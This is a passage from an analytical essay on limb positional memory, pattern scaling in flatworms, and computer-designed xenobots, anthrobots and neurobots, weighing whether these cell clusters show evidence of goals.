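Each cell stores its side of the limb, not the shape of an arm. When Otsuki and colleagues made cells throughout the limb produce a lot of Hand2, the animals grew only spikes or no limbs at all. The cells' memories have to differ for them to build a limb together. Cells have similar memories along other axes. *Limb blastema formation* describes how blastemas from the wrist, elbow and upper arm, when moved to a hind limb, grow from the ankle, knee and thigh respectively, and how retinoic acid gives blastemas the identity of a position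 closer to the body. *The cellular logic of limb regeneration* (Cherubino and McCusker, 2026) describes regeneration as communication between cells with different position memories. Together these memories could form the map of position values described earlier, but no one has found a place where the whole finished limb is represented.

### Proportions without a stored plan

Flatworms raise a further problem because their bodies keep the same proportions at very different sizes. Alan Turing showed in 1952 that chemicals that react and spread can form a pattern by themselves, and the activator-inhibitor model of the hydra is a later example. But such patterns usually have a fixed spacing, and *Growth and Scaling during Development and Regeneration* (Werner, 2016) found that they do not naturally scale with the body, so a stored set of proportions would seem possible.

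*Scaling and regeneration of self-organized patterns* (2014) describes a way to avoid this. It combines a Turing mechanism with feedback that adjusts how fast the signalling molecules break down according to body size, much as Sizzled changes the breakdown of Chordin in a frog embryo. The length of the simple gradient described earlier is proportional to the square root of spread divided by breakdown. *Nonlinear dynamics and fluctuations in biological systems* (2018) reports that *S. mediterranea* can change its length 20-fold. For the gradient to scale with the worm through changes in breakdown alone, breakdown would have to be 400 times slower in the longest worm than in the shortest.

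The model makes three testable predictions. The total amount of signalling molecules and how fast they break down should both depend on the worm's size. After an amputation, the region that produces the signal should both grow and shrink before it settles. The activity of the planarian gene *wnt11-5* rises and falls in a similar way, though other mechanisms could also cause this.

The self-maintaining Wnt gradient that Stückemann and colleagues found in planarians fits this general picture, because it controls genes for parts of the Wnt system itself. A pattern of this kind may also have several stable forms. Werner describes a hierarchy of steady states for one Turing mechanism, and a two-headed worm might correspond to one of them, which could explain why two-headed worms persist. This explains the normal-looking worms less easily, since the position genes that Durant and colleagues checked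 had their usual pattern. To account for those worms, the models would need another long-lasting variable, such as voltage, which supports Levin's view even if the variable is only a switch.

### Mixing stem cells from two species

Levin has proposed an experiment that would address head shape more directly. An experimenter would kill some of a flatworm's neoblasts, replace them with neoblasts from a species with a different head shape, and cut off the head. He uses the proposal to argue that detailed knowledge of genes and stem cells does not yet let anyone predict what would grow back. It is unclear whether anyone has completed the experiment.

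The new head might resemble that of one species, have an intermediate shape, or keep changing as cells of each species replace one another. None of these results would show whether the cells store a target. An intermediate head could form because the cells average two stored targets, or because they release a mixture of signals. A head like that of one species could form because that species' stored target overrode the other, or only because its cells released stronger signals. Even a head that kept changing could result from two incompatible sets of local rules.

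In practice, the mixture might also not stay equal. If one species' neoblasts left 10% more descendants in each round of division, the ratio would become almost seven to one after 20 rounds. The head would then change because the population of cells had changed.

The experiment would be more informative if it started with two kinds of host. One group of worms would begin with round heads and the other with triangular heads, and both would end up with the same mixture of neoblasts. The experimenter would wait until descendants of the mixture had replaced the hosts' original cells, check that the proportions still matched, and then cut off every head. If both groups grew the same kind of head, the mixture of cells would be enough to explain its shape. If each group kept regrowing the kind of head it had started with, something other than the cells' genes would have preserved the difference.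 The experimenter could then look for that variable and try to change it in an intact worm before the next cut.

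## Xenobots designed by evolutionary search

Xenobots have no normal anatomy to be judged against, but the first ones could be judged by whether they did what their makers had designed them to do. In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) used a computer to search for bodies that would travel as far as possible, then built one of the designs from frog skin and heart muscle. Kriegman and Bongard developed the search, and Blackiston and Levin worked with the tissue.

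### Breeding shapes in a simulator

The search used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated copying, random change and selection. Each design was a cluster of small cubes. Some cubes were passive, like skin, and others contracted rhythmically, like heart muscle. The program worked as follows:

1. It generated a population of random bodies.
2. It simulated the physics of each body for 10 seconds, with the muscle cubes contracting twice a second, and measured how far the body ended up from its starting point.
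3. It deleted bodies that had travelled less and replaced them with randomly altered copies of those that had travelled further.
4. It repeated the second and third steps for many generations.

A body that moved in a circle scored almost nothing, however fast it went. Bongard told Communications of the ACM that many designs failed to move or just jiggled, while a few crept forward and survived. The team ran the search 100 times from different random starting populations and kept the best design from each run.

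The first designs were useless in practice because they moved by bounding, whereas real constructs sink and never leave the floor of the dish. The bounding gait had evolved because the simulated bodies moved on dry land and could time their muscles precisely. These designs touched the ground 52.7% of the time. The team then simulated water and gave each muscle cube a random delay, and the new designs touched the ground 93.3% of the time. The program no longer controlled when each muscle contracted, so a body could travel well only if its shape and the position of its muscle turned uncoordinated contractions into movement in one direction.

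A lineage kept the same delays from one generation to the next, so a design might still have depended on them. To exclude such designs, the team scrambled the delays again and ranked the designs by how far they travelled on average. Another filter removed designs that nobody could build. Living tissue closes narrow gaps, so only notches at least 0.1 mm wide, about 12% of the body's length, lasted. The filter also rejected bodies that were more than half muscle, because muscle uses a lot of energy and the team wanted to leave room for other kinds of cell.

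### Six constructs from one design

To build a construct that could move, the team placed tissue that would become heart muscle between two animal caps, which would become skin. The layers healed together within an hour. The team later carved them to approximate the simulated body, using fine forceps and a hot wire 0.013 mm thick.

Skin from an animal cap normally grows cilia, which can propel a construct without any muscle. The simulation did not include cilia, so the team suppressed them by injecting the embryos with RNA for part of the Notch protein. Any movement then had to come from heart muscle pushing against the dish.

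Kriegman and colleagues tested one design, chosen because it was robust, stable and energy-efficient. They built six constructs and filmed them in 27 runs of 10 minutes each. The constructs moved in the direction the simulation had predicted, with P below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce such a close match less than once in 100 experiments. The same six constructs travelled much less far when they were turned upside down for another 22 runs (P below 0.0001), as the inverted design also did in simulation (P below 0.001).

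Turning the constructs over was a good control because it left the cells and the amount of muscle unchanged. If currents in the dish or twitching alone had moved the constructs, they should have gone about as far upside down as upright. But repeated runs of one construct are not independent, so 27 runs of six constructs are weaker evidence than single runs of 27 constructs would be. The paper claims success only for "at least one design".

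Leonardo Morsut, a stem cell biologist at the University of Southern California, told Communications of the ACM that the real novelty was the connection between an evolutionary algorithm and living tissue. That seems right, whatever one thinks about the cells' goals.

### What existed only in the simulator

The team also ran searches for other abilities, but several of the results never left the computer.

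| Behaviour | In simulation | In living constructs |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling | selected for distance | shown for one design |
| Pushing loose particles into heaps | appeared without selection | shown |
| Discarding chosen objects | selected for | not shown |
| Carrying an object in a pouch | selected for distance carried | not shown |
| Colliding and circling in pairs | appeared without selection | shown |

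The pouch began as a drag-reducing hole through the middle of some fast bodies. In a later search, the team required every body to have a pouch and selected for how far it carried an object. They carved a body with a hole out of frog tissue, but gave it no heart muscle.

The heart cells in the living constructs also began to contract together, which the simulation did not include. This helped the constructs move. Kriegman and colleagues present it as cells cooperating in new circumstances. But heart muscle normally contracts in coordinated waves, so the cells may just have been doing what they do in a frog.

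The constructs also closed cuts, and the paper describes them as maintaining the shape that the experimenters had imposed. But the same kind of tissue also closes any notch that is too narrow, even when the notch is part of the design, so a general tendency to close small gaps would explain both. A construct that regrew a carved leg after losing it would be better evidence that the carved shape had become a target.

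### The designers' goal and the construct's goal

The people who wrote the scoring rule chose distance as the goal. Selection acted only on simulated bodies, even when the team repeated the search after watching real constructs, so no frog cell survived because its construct had travelled far. Kriegman (2020) makes the same distinction in his doctoral thesis, *Design for an Increasingly Protean Machine*, writing that only the designs evolve and only the organisms that people build from them develop.

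A construct can serve its maker's purpose without having one of its own, like the clock in the 1943 essay on purpose. The success of the six constructs shows that the team could predict how a given arrangement of muscle would push against a dish, but not that the muscle or skin cells were trying to get anywhere.

The team compared the constructs with the simulation, turned the discrepancies into new constraints, and searched again. This process is negative feedback, but the team and its software set the desired result, measured the outcome and made the corrections, so it is not evidence that the cells correct errors.

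Turning the constructs over was a small test of whether the cells themselves had a goal of travelling. Kriegman illustrates the difference between an autonomous machine and an adaptive one with his robot vacuum cleaner, which repeatedly gets stuck on the same shoelace. An adaptive robot would sense the problem and change its behaviour to carry on. The inverted constructs did not find another way to travel as far, at least within 10 minutes. This is some evidence against a goal of travelling, but not strong evidence, because the constructs may have had no means of sensing their progress or changing how they contracted.

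A stronger test would be to build several constructs from a design that the simulation predicts will stay almost still. If they travelled anyway, and neither their shape nor ordinary muscle contraction could explain it, the cells might be contributing something like a goal of their own. If they stayed where they were, we would have no reason to think the other constructs had been trying to travel far.

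### Loose cells pushed into piles

The team's next experiments used cilia, which its earlier ones had suppressed. Animal caps form swimming balls without any sculpting, and the team had seen groups of these balls push inert particles into piles. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) replaced the particles with loose frog cells.

Researchers put 12 swimming balls of about 3,000 cells each into a dish 60 mm across with about 60,000 loose cells. They left the dish still for 20 hours, with the lights off because heat from a lamp caused currents. As the balls swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles, and the cells in each pile stuck together. Piles of at least 50 cells could grow cilia over the next five days and begin to swim. The team moved these offspring to a clean dish, let them mature, and put the 12 largest among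 fresh loose cells for the next round.

Without parents in the dish, no offspring formed at any concentration of cells the team tried, so the parents' movement was necessary in these conditions. The control does not show that the movement had to come from a living parent. Stirring the same cells with an artificial ball would help test this.

The process soon stopped. Ordinary balls produced one generation of offspring in four trials and two generations in a fifth. Each generation was smaller and less numerous than the last, until the piles were too small to swim. The Wyss Institute's press release *AI-designed Xenobots reveal entirely new form of biological self-replication* (2021) nevertheless describes xenobots building copies of themselves "again and again".

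### How a C shape added generations

To prolong the process, the team searched for a better shape for the first parents. The program simulated nine identical parents at a time among loose cells and scored each shape by

f = g + s/p

where g is the number of generations completed, s is the size of the largest pile when the process stopped, and p is the pile size needed for offspring, which the team set at 108 cubes. If a shape produced two generations and then a largest pile of 81 cubes, its score would be 2 + 81/108, or 2.75. The fraction allowed the program to prefer one failed shape to another, so it could make progress even before any shape had produced offspring.

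The team ran the search 49 times. The best shape they could build was a C, whose opening caught loose cells and held them together. They flattened developing balls of cells under a weight and carved the C with a hot wire. The C-shaped parents made larger piles than ordinary balls did, both in simulation and in the dish.

| First parents | Trials | Generations of offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary balls | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 |
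| C shapes | 3 | 2, 3, 4 |

A fungal infection ended the first of the three C-shape trials early, so the figure of two generations may be too low. Kriegman and colleagues report a P value of 0.019 for the difference. We can also count the possibilities directly. Of the 56 ways to choose which three of the eight trial results belong to the C shapes, two (about 3.6%) give a result as favourable as the real one. The improvement is probably real, but there were very few trials.

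The offspring of the C-shaped parents were balls, because nobody carved the later generations and they did not inherit the mouth that had made their parents effective. The computer's design therefore directly improved only the first round, but the larger offspring from that round could build larger piles themselves. Across all eight trials, the size of the first offspring was closely correlated with the number of generations (0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Nautilus' *The Uncanny Valley of Xenobots* (2022) also attributes the decline to the offspring's rounder shape.

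The 2021 paper also states that computer-designed clusters can do useful work as they replicate, but this result, too, came from the simulator. Simulated xenobots bumped into loose wires and sometimes connected a battery to a light. The number of lights switched on grew roughly with the square of the number of rounds, as long as someone kept supplying cells and electronic parts.

### Is it reproduction?

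John Timmer, the science editor of Ars Technica, objected that the xenobots were not making true copies of themselves. According to Pioneer Works' *These Robots Are Self-Replicating. Or Are They?*, he thought the team had only made moving clusters of cells better at gathering other cells into smaller clusters. The experimenters also supplied all the raw material, which was already living frog tissue. Blackiston himself told Nautilus it was "a really contrived, petri dish system".

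Bongard replied in Science Friday's *Diving Into The Strange World Of Xenobots* (2021) that the team had deliberately written "replication" rather than "reproduction". He uses "replication" for any process by which something copies itself. In an interview with Grow by Ginkgo (2022), he traced this use to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1940s imagined machines that would copy themselves by finding parts and assembling them. Levin conceded in the same interview that xenobots lack strong heredity and so do not form a true biological lineage, but he insisted that they do make copies.

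The main objection to calling this process replication is that the parent contributes so little to what the offspring become. Its dependence on supplied cells matters less, since every organism needs materials from outside. Von Neumann's machine contained a blueprint, a part that copied it, a part that built from it and a controller, and Kriegman and colleagues say that nothing in a xenobot clearly corresponds to these. Loose cells from an animal cap form a ball with cilia whenever enough of them come together. The offspring resemble an ordinary parent because both consist of the same kind of cell, and the offspring of a C-shaped parent are still balls. The word "replication" is defensible on Bongard's broad definition, although the parent gathers the cells without passing on a design.

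### Do xenobots try to replicate?

Levin told Grow by Ginkgo that the cells, once they could no longer reproduce as frogs do, solved the problem in a new way within 48 hours. In Popular Science's *Meet xenobots, tiny machines made out of living parts*, he says that they "learned to do this". Bongard was more cautious on Science Friday. He said the team assumed that the xenobots moved randomly, like wind-up toys, and had not investigated whether they had any agency.

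The evidence fits Bongard's assumption better. Making more xenobots is a problem for the xenobots only if it is their goal, and nothing in the experiment establishes that it is. If they were learning, their behaviour would change with experience, but the team did not report that parents became better at building piles. The same kind of swimming ball also piles up inert particles, which can never become offspring.

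In the simulation, the parents had no sensors, memory or representation of a pile, and random forces stood in for their cilia. They still pushed cubes together into piles large enough to count as offspring. Real xenobots might have abilities that the simulated ones lacked, but they would not need them to produce this result.

An experimenter could test whether xenobots seek to replicate by giving them both loose cells and inert particles that are equally easy to push. If they do, we might expect them to gather more cells than particles, or to keep adding to piles of 40 cells but not to piles of 100. The experimenter would have to allow for the cells' stickiness, which makes cells pile up more easily than particles even if the xenobots don't favor them.

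## Cell clusters that form moving bodies without a design

The swimming balls that pushed loose cells into piles formed without carving or computer design. They are a better test of what cells do by themselves, because there is no designer's goal to mistake for a goal of the cells. Researchers have since grown similar bodies from human airway cells and put nerve cells inside those made from frog cells.

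These experiments have produced new forms and new behaviour, but neither is direct evidence of a goal, because a cluster of cells can take an unfamiliar shape or swim without correcting any error. To provide direct evidence of a goal, a body would have to regain its form or behaviour after a disturbance.

### Balls of skin, airway and nerve cells

*Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality in cells* (Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest way to make a xenobot. An experimenter cuts the animal cap from a frog embryo and lays it on a firm gel with its inner surface facing up. The tissue curls into a ball within about two hours. After seven days at 14 °C, its cells have matured and it swims by beating its cilia. It lives on the yolk inside its cells, though Blackiston and colleagues found that it lives much longer when given glucose.

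Embryonic frog cells are unusually adaptable, so they might have been a special case. *Motile Living Biobots Self-Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* (Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) describes similar bodies, called anthrobots, grown from the airway cells of human adults. Each starts as one cell in a thick gel and grows over two weeks into a ball with cilia lining an inner cavity, much as they line an airway. The team then dissolved the gel and kept the balls in liquid with added retinoic acid, in dishes that cells do not stick to. Within a week, cilia covered the outside and many of the balls began to swim.

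Anthrobots are between 0.03 and 0.5 mm across. The paper gives their lifespan as 45 to 60 days in one place and four to six weeks in another. Of 2,281 balls of cells, 1,127 moved within three weeks. Most of the others also had cilia, so cilia alone are not enough to make a ball move.

Gumuskaya and colleagues had expected the cilia to move to the outside. They reasoned that contact with the gel keeps the cilia on the inside and the base of the tissue on the outside, and that the two layers can trade places without the gel. If so, each cell responds to what it touches, and no cell needs information about the shape of an anthrobot. A simple test would be to put finished anthrobots back into the gel. If the cilia turned inwards again, that would show that the surroundings determine which of the two forms appears.

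In *Engineered Living Systems With Self-Organizing Neural Networks*, Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) made "neurobots" by adding nerve cells to xenobots. Cells from an animal cap become nerve cells if they are kept apart for about three hours, so the team separated cells from about 50 embryos for three hours, let them clump together again, and placed the clumps in a fresh animal cap before it closed. The implanted cells grew branches, some of which reached towards the surface of the ball, and a fluorescent marker showed that the cells were active. By the sixth day, neurobots were larger and more elongated than ordinary xenobots. Like ordinary xenobots, they live for nine or ten days without food.

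The extra material might have caused the change in shape, so the team also made sham neurobots. These received the same kind of implant, but its cells had been separated for less than 30 minutes, too briefly to turn into nerve cells. Sham neurobots were neither elongated nor significantly larger than ordinary xenobots, which suggests that nerve growth changed the shape.

No two neurobots had the same arrangement of nerves. Fotowat and colleagues attribute this largely to the neurobots being built by hand, with implants of different sizes. But a body with a target arrangement for its nerves should reach similar results from different implants, so the nerves of neurobots show no sign of plasticity.

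### Which genes become more active

To find out whether a skin cell in a xenobot is much the same as one in a tadpole, Pai and colleagues measured transcripts, the RNA copies that cells make of their active genes, in xenobots and in whole embryos of the same age. One xenobot contains very little RNA, so they combined 50 xenobots in each of three samples. They also took three embryo samples, each combining ten embryos.

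Of 28,009 transcripts, 5,053 were less than a quarter as common in xenobots as in embryos. The team set these aside because a ball of skin is bound to lack transcripts from muscle and gut. Another 1,962 were more than four times as common in xenobots, but the comparison itself would produce many such increases, because the tissue that forms skin makes up only about a tenth of an embryo. A gene active only in that tissue, and equally active there in both kinds of body, would seem about ten times as active in a xenobot, so the team removed known skin genes from the list.

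| Transcripts left on the list | Number |
|---|---|
| More common in xenobots than in embryos | 1,962 |
| After removing genes of immature skin cells | 1,742 |
| After removing unidentified genes and duplicates | 1,078 |
| After removing genes of four kinds of mature skin cell | 795 |
| After matching the rest to human genes | 537 |

The two steps that subtracted skin genes removed 503 transcripts. The other steps removed 922, mainly for practical reasons such as a transcript having no known identity, so 537 is not an estimate of how many genes change when skin leaves the embryo.

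The skin genes came from a database of younger embryos, because no such database was available for embryos as old as the xenobots. Any gene that skin normally switches on between those ages would therefore stay on the list. Genes for building cilia also remained common on the list, perhaps because xenobots have more than twice as many ciliated cells per unit area as embryos. Skin peeled from embryos of the same age would have been a fairer comparison than whole embryos.

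Xenobots also live in saltier liquid than embryos. When Pai and colleagues raised embryos in it, only six of about 24,500 transcripts changed, so salt is an unlikely explanation. However, an embryo's outer layer shields the cells beneath it, while a freshly cut animal cap's inner surface is exposed until the cap closes.

The most relevant result for the question of goals is that the list of 537 genes included none of the main ones for making the missing inner tissues or laying out the body's axes. If the cells had the goal of building a frog, we might expect them to start replacing what they had lost. Animal caps can form other tissues when experimenters supply the right signals, but without them these cells did not visibly begin to replace the missing tissues, much like the upper half of a sea urchin embryo.

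### Are the cells exploring?

Pai and colleagues report that 96% of genes varied more in activity among xenobots than among embryos. They calculated each gene's variation relative to its average activity. The mean of this relative variation over all genes was 2.61 for xenobots and 1.25 for embryos.

These figures describe individuals, but the team had measured only pools. The average of a pool varies less than its members do, so the team multiplied the variation between pools by the square root of the number of individuals in each. Reversing that step shows what they started from:

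xenobots: 0.369 × √50 ≈ 2.61

embryos: 0.396 × √10 ≈ 1.25

By this measure the pools varied about equally, so the whole difference in variation between xenobots and embryos comes from the correction. The correction is sound if pools differ only because they contain different individuals. If they also differ for other reasons, such as the day they were prepared, the correction exaggerates the variation among xenobots more than the variation among embryos. The difference may still be real, because a separate analysis placed the three xenobot pools further apart than the three embryo pools. Measurements of single xenobots and single embryos would be much more convincing.

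The paper suggests that the cells are exploring, varying their gene activity until they find a pattern that suits their new life. Variation alone can't show this. A search should produce a lot of variation soon after the cut and less once the cells have found a pattern that works, so sampling throughout the week would help. Variation can also have more ordinary causes. Fotowat and colleagues found more variation in neurobots and sham neurobots than in ordinary xenobots, and they note that the implants mixed cells from about 50 embryos.

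Of the 537 genes on the list, 3.5% are ones that become active in human tissue after death, compared with 1.6% of the skin genes used as a control. Pai and colleagues suggest that the cells may have experienced the making of the xenobot as the death of the embryo. But 3.5% is only about 19 genes, most of them involved in immunity, stress and insulin signalling, and cutting tissue out of an embryo could activate such genes even if the rest of the embryo survived.

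The genes that were more active in xenobots also tended to be evolutionarily older than skin genes. The paper takes this as a sign that freed cells draw on their evolutionary past. A simpler reading is that the genes for cilia and basic metabolism are ancient in all animals, so more activity in them would raise the average age of the active genes.

### Circles and straight lines

Gumuskaya and colleagues filmed about 200 moving anthrobots for five hours and divided their paths into 30-second periods. The anthrobots travelled at 5 to 50 micrometres per second. A clustering program sorted the periods into circles, straight lines, curves and a mixed group. An anthrobot that circled in one period also circled in the next 92.1% of the time, and one that moved straight kept going straight 80% of the time. If these probabilities stay constant, circling lasts a little over six minutes on average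 and a straight run lasts two and a half. Xenobots circle about as persistently (95%) but are less likely to keep going straight (67%).

The team also measured the shape and cilia of about 350 anthrobots, which fell into three groups:

- **Small and smooth**, with cilia spread evenly over the surface. None of the anthrobots that the team had seen travelling belonged to this group.
- **Large and irregular**, with the most cilia. About 85% of the straight swimmers belonged here.
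- **Intermediate in size**, with cilia concentrated on one side. Here the team found 88% of the circling anthrobots.

The percentages come from only about 30 travelling anthrobots, but the pattern makes mechanical sense. When cilia are spread evenly over a ball, their pushes largely cancel out, while cilia on one side turn it. A toy boat with a bent rudder also moves in circles, and it will start circling again after a collision. So if an anthrobot returned to its usual path after a bump, that would not show that it was aiming at that path.

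The same caution applies to xenobots that seem interested in objects. Abramson and Levin show one circling a speck in its dish, though they say it is unknown whether xenobots can learn. A xenobot that simply swims in circles will also orbit anything in the middle. To tell the difference, an experimenter could move the speck and see whether the orbit moves with it.

Neurobots moved somewhat differently from ordinary xenobots. Fotowat and colleagues filmed 46 neurobots and 48 xenobots for half an hour each. The two groups did not differ significantly in distance, average speed, acceleration or the area they covered, but neurobots were idle less often. Their paths also contained more separate rhythms (P = 0.039). A steady circle has one rhythm, while a looping, spirograph-like path has more.

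It is unclear how much of this the nerves caused. Sham neurobots also scored higher than ordinary xenobots, though not significantly, and the team concludes that something other than nerve signals explains at least part of the increase. Neurobots with more nerve growth did not follow more complex paths. Nerves could also affect movement without sending signals, since neurobots had fewer ciliated cells for their area, and cilia propel them.

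### Responses to sound and to a seizure drug

Some of the genes that were more active in xenobots have known roles in hearing, including the gene for stereocilin, a protein of the inner ear. Pai and colleagues therefore tested whether xenobots respond to sound.

Researchers placed a dish on a loudspeaker and played a 300 Hz tone, turned down until the liquid did not visibly move. They filmed each xenobot for ten minutes each before, during and after the tone. Seven mature xenobots, which had been turning in circles, swam in straighter arcs during the tone and reached higher peak speeds (P below 0.01). The paper shows the size of the speed increase only in a graph. After the tone stopped, the xenobots went back to circling.

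Nine xenobots that were one day old and had no cilia yet did not move during the tone, so the vibration was not simply shaking the xenobots along. Five embryos the same age as the mature xenobots kept gliding on their cilia with no significant change. The paper concludes that xenobots respond to sound in a way that normal embryos do not.

That comparison has a serious flaw. Embryos of this age also move with their muscles, so the team had stopped this with tricaine, an anaesthetic that blocks responses to sensation. An embryo that could normally detect the tone might therefore not have reacted. The result does show that vibration doesn't speed up all cilia, but not that sensitivity to sound is new. Giving the xenobots tricaine as well would make the comparison fair. Silencing the hearing genes would also test whether the xenobots' response depends on them, which nobody has yet shown.

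Fotowat and colleagues used the drug pentylenetetrazole (PTZ) to look for the influence of nerves. PTZ causes seizures in animals by blocking receptors for the signalling chemical GABA. The team filmed 16 neurobots and 16 ordinary xenobots three times in plain liquid and once in PTZ. In the drug, the paths of all but two of the ordinary xenobots became simpler. Most neurobots' paths became more complex, but some became simpler, and the neurobots' average change was not significant. The difference between the groups was significant (P = 0.01).

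The xenobots have no nerves, so PTZ must also act on other cells, perhaps the mucus-producing cells of the skin, which have GABA receptors. The difference between the groups could come from nerve signals or from the neurobots' different skin, and the paper reports no sham neurobots in this test. Four of the neurobots had also developed in a second drug that promotes nerve growth. When the team moved other neurobots and xenobots to fresh plain liquid instead of PTZ, they found no significant difference. However, the figure's legend gives the same P value of 0.01 for that comparison, probably by mistake.

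### A scratch in a layer of neurons

Anthrobots have one effect that looks like repair. Gumuskaya and colleagues grew a flat layer of human neurons and scratched a gap in it. Single anthrobots could travel along the gap. The team then let groups of anthrobots fuse into larger clumps and laid ten of these clumps across scratches. Five stayed attached to both sides for three days, and neurons grew across the gap under all five. The new strips were about as dense as unscratched tissue, while the gap on either side stayed much emptier.

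A piece of agarose gel left on the scratch for four days did not produce regrowth, so weight and contact alone do not explain the effect. Anthrobots might release a substance that promotes growth, or neurons might grow more easily along their surface than along agarose. Tests with a clump of dead anthrobots, or with a living clump of other cells without cilia, would help to distinguish these explanations.

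The result may be useful in medicine, but it is weak evidence that anthrobots have a goal of repairing tissue. The experimenters chose where to put the bridges, and the paper does not report that anthrobots sought out damage or stopped once a gap had closed. The neurons regrew and their layer returned towards its earlier state, but nobody had disturbed the form of the anthrobots themselves.

### Recovery after damage

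Xenobots provide the clearest case of recovery, which is a form of persistence. When Blackiston and colleagues cut them about halfway through, most of the wound closed within five minutes, and the xenobots later regained their shape and kept swimming.

But a ball is the easiest shape to regain, because cells that stick together tend to round up, like a drop of oil in water. Each edge of the wound could also close without any information about the whole ball. To show that something more is happening, an experimenter would have to disturb a feature that these two processes do not restore, such as the number or arrangement of ciliated cells.

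The xenobots' return to circling after the tone is weaker evidence of a goal, because the disturbance had stopped. A car also slows down when the driver eases off the accelerator. If the xenobots had been trying to keep circling, we would expect them to drift back towards it while the tone was still playing.

Blackiston and colleagues gave xenobots a protein that permanently changes colour in light of a particular wavelength, leaving a lasting record of exposure. The record is separate from the xenobot's anatomy, as a stored target would be, but the cells do not act on it.

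Anthrobots may be the best subjects for testing whether such clusters pursue goals. Bodies made from freed cells otherwise lack a standard to compare them against, but because anthrobots differ from one another, each one's earlier shape and path could serve as its own. An experimenter could cut a circling anthrobot in half, leaving a small piece with evenly spread cilia. If form depends mainly on size, the piece should end up like other small anthrobots, smooth and evenly ciliated, and stay in place. If it instead gathered its cilia on one side again and went back to circling, something about its earlier form would have survived the cut, and the experimenter could look for what preserved it.

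## Are xenobots more than ciliated tissue?

Frog biologists had been growing the simplest kind of xenobot for decades before anyone called it a xenobot. They call it an animal cap, after the part of the embryo it comes from. If the xenobot is only an animal cap, its round shape and swimming may need no explanation beyond what embryologists already knew about frog skin.

### The animal cap in frog laboratories

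The animal cap became a standard tool largely because it forms so little by itself. In the 1960s the Dutch embryologist Pieter Nieuwkoop separated early newt and salamander embryos into two parts. The upper half, or cap, formed only disorganised skin-like tissue, and the yolky lower part only disorganised gut-like tissue. When he rejoined them, they developed into a complete embryo, including tissues that neither part had made alone.

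Frog researchers use this to test for signals. They cut out a cap, add a suspected signal protein, and see what tissue forms. Activin can make the cap form muscle, and proteins that block BMP can make it form nerve tissue. The test works only because a cap without added signals reliably makes skin.

Laboratories also use caps to study skin. *The histone H4K20 methyltransferase SUV4-20H1/KMT5B is required for multiciliated cell differentiation* (2023) treats them as organoids, small pieces of tissue that develop in a dish much as they would in the body. When the researchers blocked the production of two enzymes, the caps fell apart into single cells, probably because the cells lacked the ordinary adhesion that holds a cap together.

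Biologists also knew that the cilia on frog skin can produce movement. A tadpole's cilia sweep water from head to tail, and a young tadpole laid on a soft gel glides slowly forward. *The evolutionary conserved FOXJ1 target gene Fam183b is essential for motile cilia* (2018) describes tadpoles with a cilia gene blocked on one side of the body. They glided when lying on the untreated side and stopped when turned onto the treated side. *Mucociliary Wnt signaling promotes cilia biogenesis and beating* (2023) uses gliding speed to measure how well cilia work in anaesthetised embryos, whose muscles cannot contribute.

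### The case for ordinary tissue

The sceptical argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The simplest xenobots are animal caps.
2. Beating cilia will move a ball of tissue that is free to move.
3. Tadpoles already glide by the same means.
4. We therefore need neither a new kind of organism nor a goal to explain a swimming xenobot.

Nobody disputes the first premise, not even Blackiston, who built the constructs.

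Jamie Davies, a developmental biologist at the University of Edinburgh, relies mainly on the second. He told Scientific American (*Robots Made from Human Cells Can Move on Their Own*) that most biologists who know these frog cells "could not really see what the fuss was about". He thinks a ball with beating cilia will more or less inevitably swim once it is free of its gel, and he calls this Newtonian mechanics and an accidental function. Davies has written a review with Levin, so he is not hostile to the field as a whole.

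"Inevitable" is slightly too strong, since about half of all anthrobots stay put and most of those have cilia. But a rough calculation shows why so many balls move. In *Fluid Mechanics of Mosaic Ciliated Tissues*, Boselli, Jullien and colleagues (2021) found that each bundle of cilia on frog skin acts on the water like a small local force. Suppose a ball has 400 such bundles pushing in random directions. Their pushes largely cancel, but the typical remainder is √400 = 20 times the push of one bundle, or 5% of what they would produce if they all pushed the same way. That may be too little to overcome friction with the dish, but it will often be enough to move a ball. Random pushes also rarely balance around the centre, so the ball turns as it travels. Most xenobots would then swim in circles, each in its own circle, without aiming at anything.

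On the third premise, Kriegman says that the ball swims as fast as an early tadpole glides. The tadpole moves forwards because its cilia line up with its body, but the ball has no head or tail for its cilia to line up with.

Paul Knoepfler, a stem cell biologist at the University of California, Davis, extends the argument to healing. In *Xenobots*, a 2021 post on his blog, he suggests that a cut xenobot just sticks back together rather than healing. He also doubts that xenobots cooperate in groups, and compares them to a skin biopsy, which stays alive for a while without being an organism. Still, he leaves open whether the work is a breakthrough.

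Adhesion alone may not explain the healing, though. *Tissue mechanics drives regeneration of a mucociliated epidermis*, published in January 2020, the same month as the first xenobot paper, describes clumps of frog embryo cells that grew a new skin. Within 24 hours, the surface had mucus-producing cells and a pattern of ciliated cells like that of an embryo of similar age. Cells that only stuck together would not have produced this pattern. The paper attributes the new skin to mechanical conditions in the tissue, so each cell could respond to being at the surface without any information about the whole clump.

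A goal isn't needed to explain what xenobots have done so far, but showing that they have none would still require experiments that could detect one.

### What the makers themselves think

*Biological Robots* (2023), written by the people who made the xenobots, is the most useful document in this dispute. Blackiston and colleagues each wrote a separate section, and they disagree roughly as much as the outside critics do.

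Blackiston's view is close to Davies's. He writes that scientists had reported the movement of ciliated tissue for decades, and that the cilia and muscle in his constructs behave like windup toys. He says that the data do not support claims of cognition or of cells spontaneously inventing new functions, and that he has had his name removed from several articles that misrepresented the findings. His view is somewhat more credible because it goes against the more exciting interpretation of his own work. He is also more cautious than he and his colleagues were in the abstract of their 2021 paper, which presents xenobots as progress towards a "self-directed living machine".

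Kriegman grants that individual cells sense and respond to their neighbours, but he says there is no known mechanism by which a xenobot as a whole uses what it senses to guide its movement. Its swimming fits a model of motors that run without sensing anything, and its healing fits a model of sticky particles. Some xenobots seem to decide to turn round, or to inspect an object repeatedly. Kriegman replies that a bundle of motors with no senses moves the same way when something tips it into a new position. This reply is strong because he names a mechanism that experimenters can look for on film. But one reason no one knew of a mechanism for sensory guidance is that hardly any experiments had tested xenobots' senses by 2023.

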